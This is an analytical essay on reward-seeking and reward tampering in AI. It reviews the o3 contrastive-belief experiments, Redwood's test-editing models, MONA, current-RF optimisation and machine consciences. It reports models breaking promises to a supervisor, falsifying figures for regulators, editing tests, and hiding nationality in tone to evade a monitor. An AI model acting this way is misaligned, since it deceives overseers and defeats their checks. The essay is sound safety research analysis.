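An overseer who sees only behaviour would be pleased with both models in the left-hand column, but one of them may start cheating as soon as it believes nobody is checking. To tell them apart, a tester has to change what each model believes about the grader and see whether its behaviour changes.

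### Setting the grader against the user

The simplest way to do this is to state in the prompt what the grader rewards, which sometimes works. Højmark and colleagues asked a late checkpoint of OpenAI's o3 model (a copy saved partway through training) for a random odd number. The prompt also included what looked like a stray block of data showing that a grader would reward even numbers, and the model answered 4.

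But a capable model may suspect that it is being tested. In another trial, a model decided that the grader's stated preference was a trap and followed OpenAI's leadership instead. One model passed a test for reward-seeking by siding with the users, but it did so because it thought graders would reward it.

The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore changed the model's beliefs through further training, in a method they call contrastive synthetic document finetuning. It works like this:

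1. Choose a habit with no right answer. In Python, for example, a programmer can build a list in a single expression, called a list comprehension, or add items one at a time in a for-loop.
2. Choose somebody whose wishes will conflict with the grader's, such as the users.
3. Have a language model write thousands of documents set in a world where the grader rewards comprehensions and users prefer loops. They include news articles, memos, academic papers and style guides. Each side gets about 4,600 documents.
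4. Train one copy of the model on these documents, and a second copy on documents that swap the two preferences.
5. Give both copies the same programming tasks, and count how often each one writes comprehensions.
6. Subtract the second copy's rate from the first's.

In symbols, with R for the rate of comprehensions:

gap = R(grader wants comprehensions, users want loops) − R(grader wants loops, users want comprehensions)

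The gap would be 100 percentage points for a model that always followed the grader, −100 for one that always followed the users, and near zero for one whose choices depended on neither.

The two sides must want opposite things for the test to work. In early trials, the researchers taught models what only one party wanted, and the models assumed that others wanted it too. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, learned that EU law required comprehensions. It reasoned that the leadership would want to follow EU law, and wrote comprehensions. Similarly, a model that learns only what the grader likes might assume that users like it too and be trying to help them. Documents in which users want the opposite rule out that explanation.

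The researchers also made sure the documents didn't describe how AI models behave, because a model might simply imitate what it read. The documents state what each party prefers, and the model has to decide what to do about it.

For most comparisons they used log-odds instead of percentage points. A model that already writes comprehensions 98% of the time can raise that rate by at most two points, even if the grader's preferences strongly affect what it writes. A rise from 98% to 99% roughly doubles the odds, whereas a rise from 50% to 51% hardly changes them.

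### What changed during o3's training

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints from a training run that was meant to make o3 more capable and included no safety training. They used three coding habits and four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU law. The four parties make six pairs, so they trained 3 × 6 × 2 = 36 copies of each checkpoint. They tested the copies on 14 sets of coding tasks.

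On average, the gap in the grader's favour grew between the earliest checkpoint and the latest, whether the grader was paired with the users, the leadership or EU law. The gaps in pairs without the grader changed comparatively little, so the later model had become more responsive to the grader in particular, not just to anybody who expressed a preference. The increase was clear on short Python problems and on a task involving a promise. It was smaller and less certain on two other sets of tasks, and the researchers don't know why.

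The team also tested honesty, since quotation marks and loops don't matter much to anybody. They taught one copy of the model that the grader rewards finishing the task no matter what while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and taught another copy the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed to finish its work.

| Checkpoint | Breaks the promise if the grader rewards finishing | Breaks the promise if the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
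|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The belief that the grader rewards finishing roughly doubled the early checkpoint's odds of breaking a promise and multiplied the late checkpoint's odds by nearly 70. The same pattern appeared in a second test, where the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified figures in a report to regulators.

The late checkpoint broke its word 87% of the time, which was close to its rate before it trained on any of the documents, so they didn't teach it to do this. The other copy changed much more, and mostly kept its promise once it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. A developer could welcome this, since the model became much more honest without any examples of honest behaviour, but couldn't then rely on a good result in an honesty test. The model might be honest in the test because it expects the grader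 to reward honesty, and lie when it expects something else.

### How far to trust the measurement

A gap in the grader's favour means little if the method finds one in every model. To test the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, each to please a different party: the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, the method correctly identified which party each version had learned to please. For the version trained to please the grader, the gap between the grader and users on comprehensions was 81 points.

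The version that pleased users did worse, leaning slightly towards the grader on the other three sets of tasks when users and the grader conflicted. The researchers suggest that it had learned its role less well than the others, and that the original model already favoured the grader. They may be right, but someone measuring an unfamiliar model won't know whether the same thing has happened, so small gaps in a single model are weak evidence. A change between two versions of the same model is more reliable, because any bias in the documents should affect both.

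A fairer check used models that the team hadn't built. Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had trained two models on coding tasks, and both had learned to cheat by editing the tests. If a general interest in reward goes with cheating, these models should follow the grader more than the original models do, even on something as harmless as comprehensions. Both did, and the average gap across the grader's three opponents rose from 33 to 86 points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5. Redwood already had the impression that gpt-oss-120b had internalised its training more than Kimi K2.5 had.

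The documents never mentioned editing tests, so a narrow habit of editing tests wouldn't explain the result. Learning to cheat seems to have made these models generally more attentive to what graders want.

The result for o3 comes from one training run, and an attempt to repeat it on another model did not find the effect. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model whose developers have published checkpoints from before and after the relevant reinforcement learning. This was a course project, and Højmark and colleagues warn that they had to adjust their documents and training many times to get reliable results. The effect may therefore be missing because Olmo 3 isn't a reward-seeker or because the documents didn't work on it.

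Even so, the Olmo result counts against Meinke's strong claim, made two days later, that models are now "pretty convergently" reward-seeking. He cites an incident in which models hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He argues that surely nobody had rewarded them for that in training, so they must have generalised from pursuing high reward. But a model that had learned to finish its task by any available means might do the same. The evidence from o3 and from Redwood's models is much better, because the researchers changed the belief and measured the effect.

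Most of that evidence concerns short programming tasks. A model might reason constantly about graders when writing code but hardly at all in conversation, so a developer has to test it on the kind of work it will do.

### Does the model value reward for its own sake?

Højmark and colleagues distinguish terminal reward-seeking, in which the grader's approval is the model's final goal, from instrumental reward-seeking, in which approval is a means of protecting something else, such as the model's present goals. Their method can't tell the two apart, since both kinds of model follow the grader.

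The difference would matter once the model had gained control of its reward. A terminal reward-seeker would have the motive Bostrom describes, to keep the reward coming and protect its source. An instrumental one would have no further use for the grader and would pursue its final goal, which could be harmless or much worse.

A tester could try to distinguish instrumental from terminal reward-seekers by convincing the model that a particular grade won't affect training, release or anything else. An instrumental reward-seeker should then lose interest in that grade, while a terminal one should still want it. It would be difficult to convince a suspicious model that the grade has no consequences.

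Even a terminal reward-seeker might not want what Bostrom's AI wants. Under *Physics of RL*, its author's reply to a comment lists several things a model might have in mind when it thinks about reward: what the grader wants, what will change the model's weights, or the number in a certain memory location. Only a model that cares about the memory location has Bostrom's goal in its plain form. A model that cares about what a grader wants might gain nothing from overwriting the number if it knew the grader would disapprove. It might even behave well with no grader present, by considering what a good grader would reward.

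The evidence that models exploit flawed tests is therefore very strong, and some of it comes from models in public use. Good experimental evidence also shows that some models will alter the mechanism that sets their reward when they have access to it, as Denison's model and Redwood's models did. The o3 experiments also support a claim about motive, that a model's beliefs about the grader can determine what it does, even against the wishes of users and developers. None of these experiments establishes that a model values reward for its own sake, or found one that wanted to keep a number high for ever.

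### Testing for a guilty conscience

The same experiments provide little evidence about Bostrom's other AI, because they measure responses to graders, not guilt. In one relevant transcript, the late o3 checkpoint had learned that the grader wanted the task finished. It planned to break its promise and noted, "This is explicit deception: a broken promise with the supervisor." It then went ahead and didn't tell the user. The researchers picked this transcript because it was striking, but it is still an example of a model that could recognise wrongdoing without being deterred by it. A designer who hopes that guilt will restrain a model therefore has to test whether the model holds back, as well as whether it recognises wrongdoing.

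Developers don't say they want models to be motivated by avoiding guilt. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) say in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, their shorter account of the o3 work, that models would probably generalise better if they were "doing the right things for the right reasons". Anthropic asks Claude, in the constitution it published in January 2026, to care about the consequences of its actions and take responsibility for its mistakes, without excessive anxiety or self-punishment. That is close to the motive of the father who looks after his children because he loves them. But training could produce a different motive from the one a developer intends.

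To test for guilt avoidance, a researcher would first need to find an internal state that becomes active when the model judges that it has done wrong. This state would have to be different from the expectation of a bad mark from its grader. Otherwise, a model that was only avoiding bad marks would appear to have a conscience.

Researchers could adapt Dana, Weber and Kuang's experiment on people to a coding agent. Suppose the agent has deleted a user's files by mistake and can choose whether to open the user's complaint. It might leave the complaint unopened just to save time, so the researchers would also give it complaints about files that another agent had deleted. If it read those but avoided the ones about its own mistakes, it would be behaving as if it wanted to avoid guilt.

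The researcher could also adapt Batson's escape test by suppressing the guilt-like state right after the mistake and checking whether the agent still restored the files. An agent that restored them might only be trying to please a grader, so the researcher would need to test two copies, one that believed the grader rewarded restoring files and one that believed it rewarded moving on to the next task.

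## Change the goal and test the change

If an AI would gain by seizing its reward signal, its designer could try to guard the signal, for example by encrypting the program that computes it. Everitt and colleagues don't expect such defences to hold forever, because a capable enough agent may find a way around most of them. They would rather change the agent's goal so that it gains nothing by seizing the signal. Most such proposals are meant for the reward-seeking AI, but several also help with the AI that avoids guilt.

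### Judge plans by the present reward function

When an ordinary reinforcement-learning agent plans ahead, it scores each future state by the reward function it will have when it gets there. Let Sₜ be the state of the world at step t and Rₜ the reward function at that step. Planning at step k, the agent maximises

Rₖ₊₁(Sₖ₊₁) + Rₖ₊₂(Sₖ₊₂) + …

Everitt and colleagues would have it use its present reward function throughout:

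Rₖ(Sₖ₊₁) + Rₖ(Sₖ₊₂) + …

They call this current-RF optimisation (RF stands for "reward function"). They credit the idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who in 2007 was designing agents that could rewrite any part of their own code.

The same grid world has two rocks and one diamond that the agent can push into the goal area. This time, the reward program correctly gives 1 for each diamond and −1 for each rock, but the agent can switch the value of rocks to 1.

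| Plan | Score by the reward function in force afterwards | Score by the present reward function |
|---|---|---|
| Deliver only the diamond | 1 | 1 |
| Switch the value of rocks, then deliver everything | 3 | −1 |

An ordinary agent goes by the middle column and tampers. A current-RF agent goes by the last column and delivers the diamond.

Everitt and colleagues explain the difference with a causal influence diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects. The agent's action can affect its reward along two paths:

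- action → contents of the goal area → reward
- action → reward function → reward

The designers want the agent to use the first path. Current-RF optimisation removes the second, because the present reward function existed before the agent acted. The agent might do better if that function were different, but it can't change the past.

*Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, by Everitt, Kumar and Hutter, tests this in a similar grid world. The ordinary agent soon learned to tamper and collected more reward, but the current-RF agent was much better at collecting diamonds. The current-RF agent had to be able to use the reward function to score situations that hadn't happened, which most reinforcement-learning agents can't do.

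If the present reward function is wrong, as when the program starts with the two values swapped, an agent that foresees how the user's correction would change its later behaviour will walk around the user and collect rocks. The diagram for this agent contains a longer path, which runs from its action to its next reward function, then to its next action, and then to the contents of the goal area.

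Everitt and colleagues remove this path too, by having the agent plan as if its current reward function will never change. The agent then has no reason to avoid the user standing in its way, so it walks past, receives the correction and collects diamonds. But it has no reason to seek the correction either. If the user stood in a far corner, the agent would keep collecting rocks, so the designers have to make sure that corrections reach it.

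The proof that these agents have no reason to tamper also assumes that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. That assumption fails if people can read the function, because an agent might then rewrite it to convince them that it will cooperate.

Current-RF optimisation fixes the part of Bostrom's reward example in which the AI overwrites its reward, provided that the present reward function scores something other than the number in the register. It can also fix part of the conscience example. Suppose the landlord's AI scores its plans by the guilt its present conscience module would assign to them. Deleting the module and turning off the heating would then score badly, because the present module assigns guilt for leaving tenants in the cold. Relaxing the module's standard first would score just as badly. But the module can assign guilt only on the basis of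 information it has, so the AI could still improve its score by leaving messages unopened.

Everitt and colleagues recommend Hibbard's remedy for false or missing information, which is to calculate reward from the agent's beliefs about the world. They add that further training can change how the agent stores those beliefs, a difficulty that Hibbard's examples don't show. A robot that is 90% sure the floor is clean might store this as (0.9, 0.1) at first and as (0.1, 0.9) after more training. If the reward function still treated the first number as the probability of a clean floor, it would reward the robot for dirt. Whoever retrains the robot's model of the world therefore has to check that the reward function still interprets the model correctly.

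### Treat the signal as evidence

Another way to stop an AI from wanting the signal is to make the signal a source of information about what it should want. In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter imagine somebody who looks at the state of the world and gives it a mark according to the true utility function, which the agent doesn't know. The mark then passes through the agent's sensors:

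observed reward = d(true mark)

Here d is the delusion function, which can alter the mark as Ring and Orseau's delusion box can alter observations. If the agent has tampered with its sensors, d might return 1 whatever the mark was.

Learning from reward isn't enough to prevent this. Suppose the cleaning robot is 90% sure that a clean floor is worth 1 and a dirty one 0, and gives the reverse a 10% chance. Cleaning the floor has an expected utility of 0.9. The robot could instead leave the floor dirty and fix its sensor at 1. It would then see a dirty floor with a reward of 1, and conclude that its owner wanted a dirty floor. It expects a utility of 1 from this plan, so it tampers with the sensor. Everitt and Hutter prove that, without further restrictions, such an agent values every action exactly as an ordinary reward-maximiser does.

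Their restriction makes the agent predict its reward in two ways before it acts. One prediction comes from what it knows about the world and its sensors, and the other from what it believes is valuable. It may take an action only if the two predictions agree for every state the action might lead to. For honest cleaning, both put the chance of a reward of 1 at 90%. For the fixed sensor, the first prediction is 100% and the second is 10%, so the robot may not fix the sensor. Among the permitted actions, it picks the one with the highest value of

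Σ P(state | action) × Σ P(U) × U(state)

where U ranges over the candidate utility functions. The observed reward no longer appears in the formula, so the agent has no reason to inflate it. It can still learn from reward after acting. Everitt and Hutter compare this to a fridge: deciding to look inside shouldn't tell you that there is milk, but seeing the milk should.

The designer doesn't have to list and prohibit each way of tampering. But the theorem covers only an agent that takes one action and receives one reward. It also assumes that the two predictions agree whenever the sensors are honest, and that at least one permitted action exists. A trained system's estimates would rarely agree exactly, so an engineer would have to allow some difference, and the agent could tamper within that allowance. Everitt and Hutter leave open how to specify the agent's initial beliefs about what is valuable.

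The same idea would change the conscience example more thoroughly than locking the module would. If guilt is evidence that the AI has wronged somebody, deleting the module destroys that evidence and leaves the tenants as cold as before. An AI with the goal of not wronging tenants would have a reason to keep the module as long as it was informative. The designer would still have to give the AI an initial idea of what counts as a wrong.

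An AI could also learn values by watching people, which researchers call inverse reinforcement learning. Armstrong and Mindermann showed in 2017 that behaviour alone doesn't determine what somebody wants, because the observer also has to know how well that person plans. A man who loses every game of chess may want to win and plan badly, or want to lose and plan well. The observer can't tell which without an assumption that goes beyond the data. Most people would make the right assumption, but a designer has to write it down.

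Everitt and colleagues consider one more way to learn from people without influencing them. The agent takes as its goal whatever its owner would have told it to pursue if the agent had followed some fixed, harmless policy. A robot then gains nothing by persuading its owner to accept dust, since the owner would not have said dust was acceptable without the persuasion. But the robot might ignore a sincere change of mind if it thinks the change wouldn't have happened under the harmless policy. It might also press its owner for answers more forcefully than anyone would like, because it still benefits from learning faster.

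### Shorten the horizon

An agent that cares only about the next few rewards gains little from a plan whose rewards come later. In the Hear This Idea interview, Cohen finds it hard to imagine that an AI that cares only about the next hour would try to take over the world. But he points out that if the AI could stop the signal that ends its hour, the hour would never end. The designer then has to consider how long the AI would need to stop that signal, which may be much less time than it would need to take over the world.

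Cohen's own design puts the AI in a sealed room with a human operator, who asks it questions and rewards its answers. The AI maximises only the reward it receives before the door opens. It might flatter or manipulate the operator, but it gains nothing by influencing what the operator does after leaving. It can still learn from every earlier session, because limiting the future reward it maximises doesn't limit the past data it learns from. People outside the room would benefit only from what the operator could understand and take out of the room.

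How can a short-sighted agent do work that needs foresight? Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, a paper from Google DeepMind, get the foresight from an overseer. At each step, the agent maximises

immediate reward + approval

where approval is the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later on. The agent gets this approval at once and nothing for what actually happens afterwards. They prove that it has an incentive to influence the present state, reward and approval but not the later ones. An ordinary agent has an incentive to influence all of them.

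They compared this method with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings:

- **Writing tests.** A language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Its tests earned reward for being correct, even if they were too simple to catch mistakes. With ordinary training, the model learned to write easy tests that almost any program would pass. With MONA it earned less reward, but its programs did better on a separate set of good tests.
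- **Judging loans.** A model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten version. Farquhar and colleagues had rigged the data so that nationality predicted the right answer perfectly. The ordinarily trained model learned to hide nationality in its tone. It described the finances of an English teacher more gloomily than those of a Welsh teacher with identical figures, and a monitor that looked for mentions of nationality noticed nothing. The MONA model didn't do this.
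- **Blocking a camera.** In a small grid world, an agent had to push one box into a hole, and a camera ended the game when it saw a box go in. The ordinary agent pushed a box in front of the camera and then scored twice. The MONA agent pushed in one box as intended, but the cheating came back when Farquhar and colleagues let it plan further ahead.

These experiments are persuasive evidence that MONA helps prevent cheating that takes several steps, but it can't prevent cheating that takes only one, such as writing a program that recognises the test questions and prints the expected answers. The agent can also still gain by misleading the overseer about the action being judged. An AI that could overwrite its reward register in a single step would have as much reason to do so under MONA as without it.

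MONA also depends on how the overseer decides what to approve. In one version of the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues based approval on what a frozen copy of the model decided after reading the summary. The agent learned to influence the frozen copy through the tone of the summary, and nationality again affected the loans. Approval therefore has to rest on whether an action looks sensible in advance, not on how well it turned out. The drawback is that an overseer may reject good actions that look wrong in advance. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a brilliant move that top players first took for a blunder, and an overseer would probably not have approved it.

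*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) tests whether a trained program can stand in for a perfect overseer in the grid world with the camera. In the results released with the original code, the ordinary agent cheated 91.5% of the time and the MONA agent never did. Heath replaced the perfect approval with a learned estimate. The best version didn't cheat either, but it did the task properly only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% for perfect approval. It had trained for 1,536 steps, whereas the original agents had trained for about a million. An agent that has barely learned to push a box can't be expected to have learned to block a camera, so the absence of cheating is weak evidence that learned approval is safe.

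Giving the AI a short horizon is a poor fix for the conscience example. An AI that cared only about its guilt today would have no reason to delete its module to avoid guilt next year. But it would also have no reason to order a boiler part today to avoid guilt next week, and it could avoid guilt today by leaving a complaint unopened. An overseer would have to supply all the concern for tenants that the designer had hoped the conscience would provide.

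### Limit what the signal can pay

An agent may not bother with tampering if it can earn only a little from it. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) tested this idea with an agent that had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal on a small grid. The agent also had three needs, to see new views, pick things up and open doors. Each need began at 0.5 and grew over time, and the agent earned reward for relieving it.

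Metoyer measured the agent's overall need by its drive, D, which is the sum of the squares of the three needs. At the start, D is 3 × 0.5² = 0.75. The reward for each step is the fall in D, so over T steps the total is

(D₀ − D₁) + (D₁ − D₂) + … + (Dₜ₋₁ − Dₜ) = D₀ − Dₜ

where t is the last step. Everything in the middle cancels. Since D can't be negative, no behaviour can earn more than 0.75 in total from relieving needs, and discounting doesn't raise this limit. Reaching the goal brings a separate reward of up to 1.

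Metoyer then gave the agent a button that reset all its needs to zero. An ideal agent would press it once or twice and still go to the goal. On every layout Metoyer checked, the best route that reached the goal while using the button was worth at least 1.46, while an agent that never reached the goal could get at most 0.75. But agents trained with PPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm, learned the task in only 2 of 80 runs with the button, compared with 71 of 80 without it. In a second task, they succeeded in none of 20 runs with the button and all 20 without it.

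The agents' behaviour stayed close to random, and when needs grew slowly they pressed the button less often than chance. Metoyer suggests, but hasn't tested, that a nearly random agent already presses the button often enough to collect almost all the available relief, and that this relief drowns out the rare reward for reaching the goal. His results show that a limit on reward can remove the incentive to abandon a task without ensuring that a real learner does it.

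Penalising each button press helped agents learn the task. With a penalty of 0.01 per press, they learned it in 3 of 20 runs, and with a penalty of 0.1, they learned it in all 20. Metoyer, who designed the test, had predicted that a penalty of 0.1 would not be enough and that only about 3 runs would succeed.

Pressing the button is more like deleting a conscience than gaining an endless supply of reward, because guilt also has a best possible level, which is zero. The penalty for pressing the button works like the burst of guilt that a conscience module might produce when the AI tries to remove it. In his small grids, Metoyer easily found the right penalty by trying several. A designer can't safely do that with an AI that gets only one chance to remove its conscience.

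### Make the agent more cautious

Cohen and colleagues discuss short horizons and inverse reinforcement learning together with imitation, quantilisation and risk aversion. They have concerns about all five.

An imitation learner predicts what a person would do and does that, so it has no reward to seize. Cohen and Hutter, in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that even an advanced imitator would probably not cause human extinction, and they answer six arguments to the contrary. Most of these involve a subroutine inside the imitator that starts to pursue its own goals. An imitator also copies people's mistakes and may be of little use for work that no person can do.

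Quantilisation, proposed by Jessica Taylor, is a compromise between imitation and maximising. The agent considers the actions a person might take, ranks them by expected reward, and picks at random from the top few per cent. If it picks from the top 1%, no action is more than 100 times as likely as it was for the person. A disastrous action that the person had a one-in-a-million chance of taking then has at most a one-in-10,000 chance. That risk is low for a single decision, but over 10,000 independent decisions the chance of at least one disaster could reach 63%.

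Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe a pessimistic agent that considers a set of plausible world models and picks the plan with the best expected reward under the least favourable one. Suppose the agent doesn't know whether its reward comes from the number on the magic box or from what the camera sees. Honest work earns 0.8 under both hypotheses. Holding up a piece of paper marked "1" earns 1 under the camera hypothesis but perhaps 0 under the other, so the agent works honestly.

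This protection lasts only as long as the box hypothesis is plausible. If somebody happens to walk past the camera with a "1" printed on a shirt, the agent may learn that its reward depends on what the camera sees. A designer could make the agent consider more models, but then it would expect disaster from almost anything new, including most of the useful things it might do.

### Build a conscience that isn't the goal

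In Bostrom's example, the machine's final goal is to avoid a bad conscience, but engineers who have built machine consciences usually give the machine some other goal and use the conscience to restrict how it pursues that goal.

In *An Ethical Adaptor* (2009), Ronald Arkin and Patrick Ulam gave a simulated military robot a variable they called guilt. Before an attack, the robot estimated how much harm it would do to civilians and their property. If the actual harm was greater, its guilt rose, and it could not fall during the mission. Arkin and Ulam grouped the robot's weapons by destructive power, and the robot lost permission to use more of them as its guilt passed successive thresholds. At the highest level, it could not use lethal force at all.

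This variable works like a fuse. The robot doesn't try to keep its guilt low and can't reset it, so the simulation doesn't test what a cleverer machine would do. A robot that cared about finishing its mission would have a reason to keep its weapons, and it could do so by exaggerating its estimates of harm, because the actual harm would then rarely exceed them. This is the same trick as warning tenants that the heating will fail. A separate rule against attacks with high expected harm would make the trick less useful, but only if the robot had to give both rules the same estimate.

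Dan Hendrycks and colleagues built a conscience for agents that play text adventures in *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (2021). They went through 25 games and labelled the morally significant things a player could do, such as theft and killing. They then took an agent that was learning to score points, and added a language model trained to recognise descriptions of wrongdoing. Whenever this model judged an available action to be wrong, the program subtracted a fixed amount from the value the agent placed on it:

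adjusted value = expected future score − penalty if the action looks wrong

The agent then chose actions by their adjusted value. With the conscience, it did considerably less harm and got about as far in the games as it did without it. But the agents completed only a few per cent of each game on average, and it is easier to avoid doing harm when an agent doesn't get past the early part of a game.

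A later project, *Do the Rewards Justify the Means?* (Pan, Chan and colleagues, 2023), used 134 longer stories in which players choose from a list of actions, so even a weak agent could reach difficult moral choices. Agents trained only for points behaved worse than ones that chose at random. With a similar conscience, they did less harm but also scored fewer points.

These agents couldn't disable their consciences because the games contained no action that affected the conscience. An agent that could edit its own program would have a reason to remove the penalty, since it lowered the agent's score, unless the conscience also classified the removal as wrong. Even without access to the program, an agent could learn to do harm in several steps that each sounded innocent. The landlord's AI might never choose "leave the tenants in the cold", but it could cancel a service contract in June and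 decline an expensive repair in January.

These experiments are still useful to a designer because they show that a conscience can restrain an agent that isn't trying to satisfy it, at least in games where the agent can't tamper with its conscience. For the conscience to keep restraining a more capable AI, the designer would also have to give the AI a reason to keep it. The father who refuses the drug has such a reason, because he cares about his children.

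### Ask for what we meant, or for what is right

In his thirteenth chapter, Bostrom suggests telling the AI how to work out the right standard instead of giving it the standard, since nobody can write down everything that matters. He calls this indirect normativity.

One version is to have the AI do what we meant. Taken literally, this isn't precise enough, because people often haven't thought about the case in question and sometimes mean something foolish. Bostrom considers a more careful proposal, Eliezer Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, in which the AI would try to do what humanity would want if we knew more, thought faster and were more the people we wished to be. It would act only where those improved wishes agreed.

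Another version is to have the AI do what is morally right. If our present moral beliefs are badly mistaken, an AI with this goal could discover the mistake and avoid acting on it. But there may be no moral facts to discover, or they may demand more than we are willing to give. In Bostrom's example, the right act is the one that produces the most pleasure, so the AI might turn everything, including us, into whatever kind of matter produces pleasure most efficiently. He therefore also considers a compromise, in which the AI follows our extrapolated volition as long as this is morally permissible.

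Both versions fix the underlying problem in the two examples. Humanity, if better informed, would not wish for a large number in a register, and letting tenants freeze would still be wrong after an AI deleted its conscience. An AI with either goal would treat reward and guilt as evidence of how well it was meeting that goal.

Giving an AI such a goal is difficult. A designer can easily program a register, but nobody knows how to write a program that refers to what is right. If the designer trains the AI on people's moral judgements, it may learn to aim at what its trainers call right. It would then be aiming at a signal again, and could satisfy its goal by changing what they say. Bostrom's proposals describe good goals, but the designer still needs something like value reinforcement learning to give them to an AI.

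### Test the repaired goal

A repaired goal needs testing as much as the original did. A useful first test comes from *Value learners & wireheading*, which imagines that the AI has a magic button. If the button would achieve the shortcut at no cost and no risk, would the AI press it? The point of the magic is to stop the designer from relying on the AI's present weakness. This suggests a short checklist:

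1. **Free shortcut.** Would the AI press a button that set its signal to the best possible value?
2. **Correction.** Would it resist if its designers changed the goal?
3. **Ignorance.** Would it gain by not finding something out?
4. **Cheapest success.** What is the easiest way to achieve the new goal, and would anybody want it?
5. **Real training.** Does a learner that has the shortcut available still learn the task?

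The first four are thought experiments, so a designer can try them before building anything. In one repaired version of the cleaning robot example, the robot's goal is to keep the floor clean, as measured by applying its present reward program to its best model of the room, and it plans as if that program will never change. In one repaired version of the landlord example, the AI must collect rent but reject any plan that its present conscience module would condemn if given all the information the AI could readily find.

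| Test | Cleaning robot | Landlord's AI |
|---|---|---|
| Free shortcut | Doesn't press, because a larger number in the register leaves the floor as it was | Refuses to delete its module if it foresees that it would then cut the heating |
| Correction | Doesn't resist, but doesn't seek correction either | May resist a change that its present module condemns |
| Ignorance | Gains nothing by covering its camera, if its model separates the floor from the picture | Gains nothing by leaving complaints unopened, if "readily" covers them |
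| Cheapest success | Locks the family out of the room | Gets tenants to sign away their right to heating, if its module accepts their consent |

The first two rows conflict. The robot accepts correction because it ignores how a new reward program would change its later behaviour. If the landlord's AI planned this way, it would see no harm in deleting its conscience, because it would assume its behaviour would stay the same. If it foresees the change, it won't delete its conscience and will protect it from accidents, but it will also resist a designer who wants to correct a mistake in that conscience. Everitt and colleagues describe the same trade-off for reward functions. The designer of the landlord's AI might want it to accept changes from people and refuse to make its own, but then it must not be able to persuade people to make the changes it wants.

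The fifth test needs an actual experiment. Metoyer's agents would have passed a thought experiment, since reaching the goal was worth more to them than the button alone could be. A designer should train a small version of the robot with a working button and see whether it still cleans.

The robot has already failed the fourth test, so its goal needs another change. The designer could add that the family must be free to come in. The designer would then need to run all the tests again on the new goal, because the robot might let the family in but spend the evening vacuuming around them.
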